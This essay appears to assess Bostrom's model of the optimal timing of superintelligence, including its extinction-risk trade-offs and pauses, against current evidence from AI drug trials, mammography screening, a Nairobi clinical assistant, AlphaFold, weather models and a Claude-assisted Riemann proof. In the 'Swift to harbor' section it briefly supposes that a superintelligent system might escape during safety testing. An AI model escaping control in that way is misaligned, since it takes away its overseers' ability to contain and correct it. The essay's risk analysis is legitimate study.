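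Discounting matters most when research is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and an average of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%, so the table changes from "now" to "never" for a 50% risk that research can't reduce. But Bostrom points out that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better as well as longer, because impatient people would want the better life sooner.

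He also proves that some risks would be too high to justify launching, even for an infinitely good prize. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future, people should launch immediately only when the risk is below about 19%. At today's death rate, the limit would be about 7%. Above the limit, waiting improves people's chance of reaching the prize, because the reduction in risk outweighs the chance that they die during the wait.

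### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more detailed model, which separates the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building it and using it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. In his examples, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

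If people delay before that burst of progress, more of them die while safety improves little, but if they launch before using it, they miss the safety gains that take the least time. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to pause, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system is five years away and launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause at the end is four to nine months, depending on how well the earlier research goes. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is about 16 months.

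The advice depends on those rates of progress, which Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. If research on today's weaker systems were nearly as productive as research on stronger ones, there would be less reason to rush towards the stronger ones. Testing the finished system could also be dangerous if it might escape during the tests.

It may also be hard to pause before full deployment. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals. But he says such leads now last only a few months, so a 16-month pause would probably need rivals or governments to agree to it. Racing to reach the point where the pause would begin could make that agreement harder to get.

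Government-imposed pauses worry him more. They could push the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. AI might also advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it. He says that for these and other reasons his analysis does not support any particular policy.

Bostrom also considers people who don't know how dangerous their system is and have to rely on imperfect tests. They start by giving equal weight to seven possible risks between 1% and 99%, and launch when the test results are good enough. In his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4% and 21%. This strategy maximizes their own life expectancy, but in most of the scenarios it means accepting a risk of extinction of about 10% or more.

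### What the model leaves out

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. One reader on the forum where he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared this to advising someone who doesn't mind killing others in order to avoid dying. The reader added that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom had already told another critic there that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be "a component in a more plausible complex view" and so is worth working out.

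That is a fair defence of the exercise, but even a little concern for later generations changes the results a lot. If the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula implies that people should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. If they would give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would fall to 16%.

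Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the survival of humanity instead of individual lives. Delay is dangerous in the model because humanity might destroy itself in some other way before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI is 10%. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 when we count the deaths of people now alive. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept even more risk.

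Some of Bostrom's readers shared Häggström's complaint that the paper neglects people's wishes, such as for their children to thrive and for the world to continue after them. Bostrom considers love for relatives but thinks its effects may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents. Someone with no children may still care whether there are people in 500 years, but Bostrom leaves that concern for later work.

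His model also makes no distinction between a 97% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the share of humanity that a launch kills. A launch certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would therefore be close to break-even if the other three lived for 1,400 years. Most people would call such a launch mass murder. Bostrom has answered that the simple model ignores how gains and losses fall on different people, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance. With the first point, he concedes that a longer average life isn't enough to justify a launch.

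People may also quote the numbers without their limits. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* already repeats the claim that superintelligence would lengthen the average life at any chance of extinction up to 97%. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract, including its claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The abstract mentions the person-affecting view, but a reader who doesn't know the term could easily miss how much that view excludes.

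When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted this kind of misuse, Bostrom agreed it was plausible and said he was not good at staying on message. He has also said that the 97% is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and isn't meant to be an acceptable risk. But the table that gives the figure is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", so he is partly to blame for the misunderstanding.

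A more damaging objection is that Bostrom barely examines whether medicine could lengthen life without superintelligence, though he shows that it would matter. Suppose the system already exists, the risk is 50% and people discount the future at 3% a year. The best pause is about 16 months at his usual death rate, but more than six years if medicine has already given everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. With a discount rate of 1.5%, it is about 15 years. Even before the treatments exist, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people were confident that most age-related decline would end within five years.

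But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of safety research in great detail. He has replied that work on ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. That reply also supports the compromise of speeding up narrow systems first, because with lower death rates, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence.

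## What machine learning has achieved in medicine

Bostrom leaves open how much medicine could lengthen life without superintelligence. Some evidence already exists, because doctors and drug companies use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Their results help test both the promise of cures and the charge that it is hype.

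Some results are better evidence about patients' health than others. A molecule that works in a dish may do nothing in a person. A scan that finds tumours earlier helps only if earlier treatment helps. Suppose a cancer will kill a woman at 70 whatever her doctors do. If a better scan finds it when she is 60 instead of 65, she lives with the diagnosis for ten years instead of five but doesn't live any longer. Doctors who make fewer mistakes should have healthier patients, though many patients recover in spite of mistakes. The most convincing trials show that patients live longer or feel better, and so far few trials of AI have shown either.

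### A drug for scarred lungs

Drug companies test a new medicine on people in three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether it is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 provides early evidence of whether it helps patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing drug in a larger group, and regulators then decide whether doctors may prescribe it.

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can find a new treatment from scratch. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't usually stop it. Insilico's software picked a protein called TNIK as the target, and generative AI then helped design a molecule that blocks it. Choosing a target is harder than designing a molecule, so a success here would mean more than if AI had only designed the molecule.

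AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that Insilico found the molecule in 18 months and finished phase 1 30 months after starting the search. The company then ran a phase 2a trial, a small, early version of phase 2, with 71 patients in China. Seventeen took a placebo, and 18 took each of three doses. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what.

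After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less. Both figures are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a gain of 11 to 186 ml on the highest dose, and from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml on the placebo. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious medical problems during the trial, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. The disease may have caused some of these problems, but a larger trial is needed to find out. The results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

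Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in a larger, phase 3 trial, which will treat patients for 52 weeks. The company plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres and measure how much lung capacity they lose in a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in 2029 or 2030, three to four years after the start of phase 3, if all goes well. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists a separate American phase 2a trial for 60 patients, which could show whether the early result holds outside China.

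### The pill that may be called the first AI drug

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is much closer to approval. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that in two phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients, the drug cleared or almost cleared the scalp in about three-quarters of those who took it, compared with 7% and 13% of those on a placebo. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, a rival pill, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu. Takeda, which owns the drug, says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its application and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

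Calling zasocitinib "AI-designed" is generous, though the trade press already does so, as in BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. The biotech firm Nimbus Therapeutics began its computer search with the software company Schrödinger in late 2011, according to LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), a history by one of Nimbus's investors. Schrödinger describes the software as "physics-based" on its site Extrapolations. The software estimated how tightly each candidate would bind to the target protein by simulating the forces between atoms, which a program can do without learning from examples.

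A Takeda executive, Graham Heap, told Dermatology Times that artificial intelligence let the researchers design and screen far more compounds. Computers clearly helped, but the best-documented contribution came from physics-based modeling. The case for the target rested on human genetics, and Sotyktu acts on the same protein. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, it will have taken more than 15 years from the first search. Approval would be good news for people with psoriasis, but it would be poor evidence that machine learning can choose targets or bring drugs to patients quickly.

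### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The most widely cited success rates for AI-discovered drugs come from a 2024 analysis linked to the Boston Consulting Group. Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, presents it as an encouraging sign. The analysis counted as "AI-discovered" any drug, vaccine or antibody that AI had found or designed, drugs aimed at a target that AI had chosen, and existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that 24 such molecules had finished phase 1 by December 2023, and 21 of them had succeeded.

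| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | Drugs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80–90% succeed | 40–65% succeed |
| Phase 2 | About 40% succeed | 29–40% succeed, depending on the source |
| Phase 1 to approval | Too few have finished | About 8% succeed |

With only 24 molecules, the true phase 1 success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. Even 68% is above the usual rate, so luck is not an obvious explanation. But the companies may have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports the objection that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional one for the same target.

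The phase 2 figure matters more for cures. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI seems good at producing well-behaved molecules but does not yet make it more likely that acting on the chosen target will help patients. That fits what the drugmakers say about where most drugs fail. AI drugs would look somewhat better than average in phase 2 as well if compared with the lower general success rate of 28.9% in *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*, but there have been too few to tell.

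If the phase 1 improvement is real and nothing else changes, raising the phase 1 success rate from 52% to 87.5% would lift the share of drugs that go from phase 1 to approval from 8.1% to about 14%. That would be a big gain for the industry, though about six in seven drugs would still fail. Even this estimate may be too high, because a safe but ineffective drug that passes phase 1 will fail in phase 2.

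Several AI drugs have already disappointed. Recursion Pharmaceuticals reported limited efficacy for its REC-994, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Another AI-designed drug, DSP-1181, appeared safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies drop drugs for commercial as well as medical reasons, so the decision needn't mean the molecule was bad. Most conventional drugs fail too, and we can learn little from a handful of failures.

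No new molecule that AI designed, and no drug for a target that AI chose, appears to have won approval by late 2026. FDA records don't show whether a company used AI to discover a drug, as IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out, so nobody can confirm this from an official list. If existing drugs count, AI has contributed to at least one approval. In 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID. Trials found that it saved the lives of some hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in 2022. This is a real achievement, but it was quick partly because the drug already existed and doctors knew its side effects.

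### Reading mammograms in Sweden

The most persuasive evidence for AI in everyday care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The program also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University.

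Early results showed that this cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Screening that catches dangerous tumours in time should leave fewer interval cancers.

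*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a final count of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% fall. That is one fewer for about every 5,000 women screened, and it could easily be chance, since the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse than ordinary screening if they could rule out a 20% rise, and AI narrowly met that standard.

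Screening also caught a larger share of cancers in the AI group, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and false alarms were equally common in both groups. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that AI was mostly finding harmless tumours. The AI group also had fewer of the larger and more aggressive interval cancers, though these differences were small and the researchers reported them only descriptively.

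MASAI shows that, with AI, radiologists can do the same work in little more than half the time without missing noticeably more cancers, though it doesn't show that AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Radiologists are in short supply, so this could let a health service screen women who now have to wait. Swedish cancer charities, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial, so the result is hard to dismiss as marketing.

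### An assistant in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of college training and a year's internship see most patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general language model, to read their notes during each visit. A green mark meant no concern, a yellow one offered advice, and a red one warned of possible danger. Clinicians had to read a red alert before continuing but could then ignore it.

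*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool that supports clinical decisions. Clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients didn't report a clear benefit, however. When the clinics called them later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

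Several OpenAI employees co-wrote the study, and the company had reason to hope for a good result. There is also some doubt about the findings on errors, because independent doctors judged the errors from the clinicians' notes, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make the care look better than it was. But the fuller notes could also reflect better care, since a clinician who is prompted to ask a missing question has more to write down.

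*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of 9,691 patients in the same network. None of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients treated with AI support and 2.0% of those treated without it.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The adjustment was sensible because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, but the result was still compatible with anything from a 45% fall in the odds to an 8% rise. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool made patients healthier, but it ruled out a very large effect, since the best plausible case was 13 fewer failures for every 1,000 patients.

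Notes and treatment plans improved again. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefits is "much more challenging, particularly in everyday primary care". About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so there was little room to do better. Clinicians also fully followed the red alerts in only about 20% of the 1,000 cases that experts reviewed, although the experts thought 92% of the alerts were at least mostly safe and appropriate. Penda's standards were already high. An earlier system of simple rules, without AI, had helped raise the share of care that followed national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

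A small benefit could still be worth having, because the language model cost about four cents per patient. The trial's central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8, excluding staff and software. Researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in deaths and hospital stays.

An average can also hide a large benefit to one patient. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says that without the tool she would have missed this sign of a heart defect and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. The story shows that the tool can help, but rare harms would be just as hard to see in the average. The experts judged about 4% of the red alerts they reviewed to be unsafe or inappropriate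 to some degree, though none of the serious events in the trial appeared to result from the tool.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

A tool can improve care while leaving doctors less able to work without it, an effect researchers call deskilling. In 2025, researchers found signs of this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Doctors who had become used to AI found fewer growths when they worked without it than they had before they started using it. The study was observational, so the drop may have been caused by something else that changed during the same period, such as the mix of patients or the number of procedures each doctor had to fit into a day.

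If the effect is real, the benefit of AI remains wherever the system is always on, but the effect would matter when the system fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without it. It would also matter while the AI is running, because someone has to notice when it is wrong. A clinician in Nairobi who receives one of the unsafe alerts needs enough skill to reject it.

Clinicians may also learn from a tool. During the first Penda study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had AI Consult, which suggests that they were avoiding mistakes before the tool flagged them. They may only have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Agweyu and colleagues call for research on which designs help clinicians learn and which let their skills decay. A simple test would be to switch the tool off for a random week and see how its users do.

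Patients who consult chatbots on their own have less protection because there may be no clinician to catch an error. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed new studies, including a randomized trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he advises patients not to rely on publicly available models to diagnose themselves or to decide how urgently they need care. This warning may not hold for later models, but a high score on a medical exam won't show that it no longer applies, because exam questions supply the symptoms that a patient would have to know to mention. OpenAI itself describes a "chasm" between what its models can do and how people use them.

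### Real benefits and a distant deadline

The MASAI trial alone shows that the medical benefits of AI are not just hype. Critics can still say that the proven benefits are modest and that some come from tools very different from the systems that frighten people. The mammography program, for instance, is a narrow system that could not plausibly threaten humanity, so its success does not excuse taking risks with superintelligence.

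The same results offer little support for Amodei's forecast that AI could help cure most diseases in a decade. None of the AI tools here has eliminated a disease. But the forecast is about a far more capable system, so GPT-4o's failure to improve health measurably in Nairobi doesn't refute it. The time that trials take is better evidence against the forecast, because it would limit a more capable system too.

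Rentosertib gives a rough idea of that time. Insilico needed two and a half years to reach the end of phase 1 and about four more to reach phase 3, and the trial's lead investigator expects another three or four before approval. A drug started today and developed at that pace would win approval in 2036 or 2037, at Amodei's deadline or just after it, even if it worked the first time. Cancer drugs take longer still. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* estimates that their trials take 10.8 years on average. For most diseases to disappear by the deadline, drugs would have to get through testing faster and succeed far more often than they do now, and patients everywhere would have to receive them soon after approval.

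Sceptics should change their minds if AI starts choosing better drug targets. If rentosertib succeeded in phase 3, that would show that AI had done so once. A phase 2 success rate of 58%, twice the lower general figure of 29%, would be much stronger evidence if enough drugs had been tested. Four successes in ten drugs could easily happen at either rate, but with fifty drugs we would expect about 15 successes at the lower rate and 29 at the higher. Sceptics should also become less sceptical if women screened with AI die less often of breast cancer, or if a much larger trial in clinics like Penda's finds fewer deaths with AI.

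Optimists should lower their hopes if the newer AI drugs still fail in phase 2 as often as other drugs, or if rentosertib's promising early results aren't repeated in a larger group of patients. A single failed drug should lower their hopes only a little. If phase 3 and approval still take three or four years, the drugs that are supposed to end cancer and Alzheimer's must enter phase 3 by about 2033 to meet the 2036 deadline. Anyone will be able to check by looking for them in public clinical trial registers.

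## What machine learning has achieved in science, and whether it took general systems

Testing a new drug takes years, but meteorologists can check a forecast within days and a computer can check a proof within hours. Sciences outside medicine therefore give earlier evidence of what machine learning can do. They also help test many critics' argument that narrow systems such as AlphaFold can supply the benefits of AI without the danger.

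### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does in the body. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2021 researchers had found the shapes of about 100,000 proteins. DeepMind used their results to train AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the order of the molecules in its chain.

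DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a 2020 contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a typical error of about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's error was nearly three times as large. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

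Millions of people could look up those predictions without biology advancing much, so what they did next matters. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new structures from their own experiments, and that these were more likely to be unlike any known structure. Clinical papers were also twice as likely to cite research related to AlphaFold as to cite typical work in structural biology. AlphaFold may not have caused the whole difference, because the busiest laboratories may have adopted it first, and a citation in a clinical paper doesn't show that the research led to a treatment.

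Some individual discoveries are easier to trace to AlphaFold. Deneke and colleagues (2024), in *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, used it to look for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. It predicted that one called Tmem81 joins two others on the sperm's surface, and animal experiments supported the prediction. Biologists still need such experiments. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with laboratory data and found that even some very confident ones were wrong in places, so they advise treating the predictions as hypotheses.

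### Tomorrow's weather

A conventional forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. DeepMind trained its program GraphCast on about forty years of past weather instead. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, and repeats this step until the forecast covers ten days.

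*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared the AI model GraphCast with one of the world's best weather models, the main one used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. In February 2025 the European centre began running its own AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. The centre said AIFS was up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousand times less energy.

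AIFS still needs the older methods, because it starts from an estimate of today's weather that the physics-based system helps to produce. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the European centre's physics-based model did better than leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. A program that learns from past weather has no example of a record before it happens, while a physics-based model uses physical laws that still apply in unprecedented conditions.

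### New materials that were not so new

Machine learning has a much poorer record in materials science. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that an AI tool had helped more than 1,000 scientists at a company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Acemoglu, whose estimate of AI's economic effects is low, praised the paper. In May 2025 MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The paper therefore doesn't show whether AI can speed up materials research.

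DeepMind's materials program, GNoME, produced real results, but chemists disputed their importance. In November 2023 DeepMind said that GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) looked through the list and found very little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many contained scarce radioactive elements, which would make them impractical for most uses.

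The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make new materials as well as predict them. AI chose the recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. The A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. But Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought the robots had probably made a known compound in about two-thirds of the claimed successes. In these cases, the computer had predicted a crystal with each element in its own place, while in the known version some elements share places at random.

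AlphaFold was tested on protein structures that were still unpublished, so its makers couldn't have fitted it to the answers. GNoME's long list of predictions was much harder to judge, because it described crystals that didn't exist yet and there were no known results to check it against.

Even tools that work may change science for the worse. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI seems to draw researchers towards subjects that already have plenty of data.

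Ambitious scientists may take up new tools sooner, so AI probably explains only part of their success. The narrowing is modest, but it matters for Amodei's forecast because he expects most progress to come from a few discoveries that open up new lines of work. Researchers crowded onto the same well-measured problems may publish a lot without making many such discoveries. But most of the papers appeared before general systems could do research by themselves, and such systems might have a different effect.

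### Claude and the enzyme

In September 2026 Anthropic said that a general system, its language model Claude, had made a discovery of the kind Amodei hopes for. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The scientists had asked Claude to search public databases for interesting and unfamiliar reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude worked on this for 21 hours. The copies examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out about 3,500 candidates and narrowed those to the 20 most promising (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*).

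While reading the raw DNA of a large virus that infects bacteria, one copy of the AI agent flagged a row of evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. CRISPR also has a row of repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the find in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The repeating units are about 200 DNA letters each, with a partner gene next to them, and they appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The researchers called the system ART.

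Biologists already knew about the enzyme. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) explains that in 2021 a team published the genome of one such virus, from American pig farms. The team identified the enzyme but didn't describe the repeats or the partner gene.

Nobody yet knows what ART does, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Amodei still wrote on X of "a molecular machine that we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Salon reports that he also presented the finding as a possible step towards curing most diseases in five to ten years. Shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

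A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his own unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding". His complaint prompted The Irish Times' headline *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the RNA that goes with them more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He says the group used the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found on its own. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude.

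Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and wasn't claiming it had. He said information about his research might have got into Claude's training data, or Anthropic's scientists might have supplied more knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He thought the second explanation more plausible. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its molecular biologists couldn't see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

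His account makes it more likely that the pattern is real, since a second group found it too. It also means that Claude probably wasn't first, even if Anthropic was first to publish. It is harder to say whether Claude worked alone. Anthropic tested seven of its models on the same DNA, and when the researchers pasted it into the question, the four most capable models detected the repeats at least 90% of the time. When one of them had to open the DNA in files, with software to analyse it, its success rate fell to 32%, partly because it often didn't read a long enough stretch. The high scores suggest that a model could have spotted the repeats without Mestre's drafts, but spotting repeats in DNA it has been given is much easier than picking out the right virus from thousands. An outside auditor could help settle this by searching Claude's training data for the drafts, and Anthropic could help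 by publishing every instruction its scientists gave, including those for any searches that failed.

Other biologists mostly thought the result was interesting but the publicity was excessive. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing". Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Dimitri Perrin of the Queensland University of Technology thought the system was "CRISPR-like in its architecture" but saw no evidence yet that it works like CRISPR. Gebru dismissed the announcement as hype.

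Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Yoon, the lead author, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background know where to look and which of 20 reports is worth a month of laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still saw "a real shift", because Claude had to judge what was interesting in the data, whereas earlier tools only analysed what scientists gave them.

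That seems right to me as a description of the search, but the claim about gene editing went well beyond the evidence.

### A proof in 17 million lines

General systems have done far more in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with an internal version of Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

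The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, such as 7 and 11, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, while the actual number is 78,498. The hypothesis sets a tight limit on how large such errors can become. Formally, it is about the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2.

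Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that Claude "far outpaced me" towards the end and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

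Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so people could trust it even though its author doesn't fully understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had run the 17 million lines of code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it, not an easier statement. Several separate programs then checked the reasoning, and two of them have been proven unable to accept a false argument, as long as the standard foundations of mathematics are sound.

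Within days, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof themselves and found no errors. Rubinstein has also begun writing an explanation for human readers, which has reached 265 pages and still has gaps. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay.

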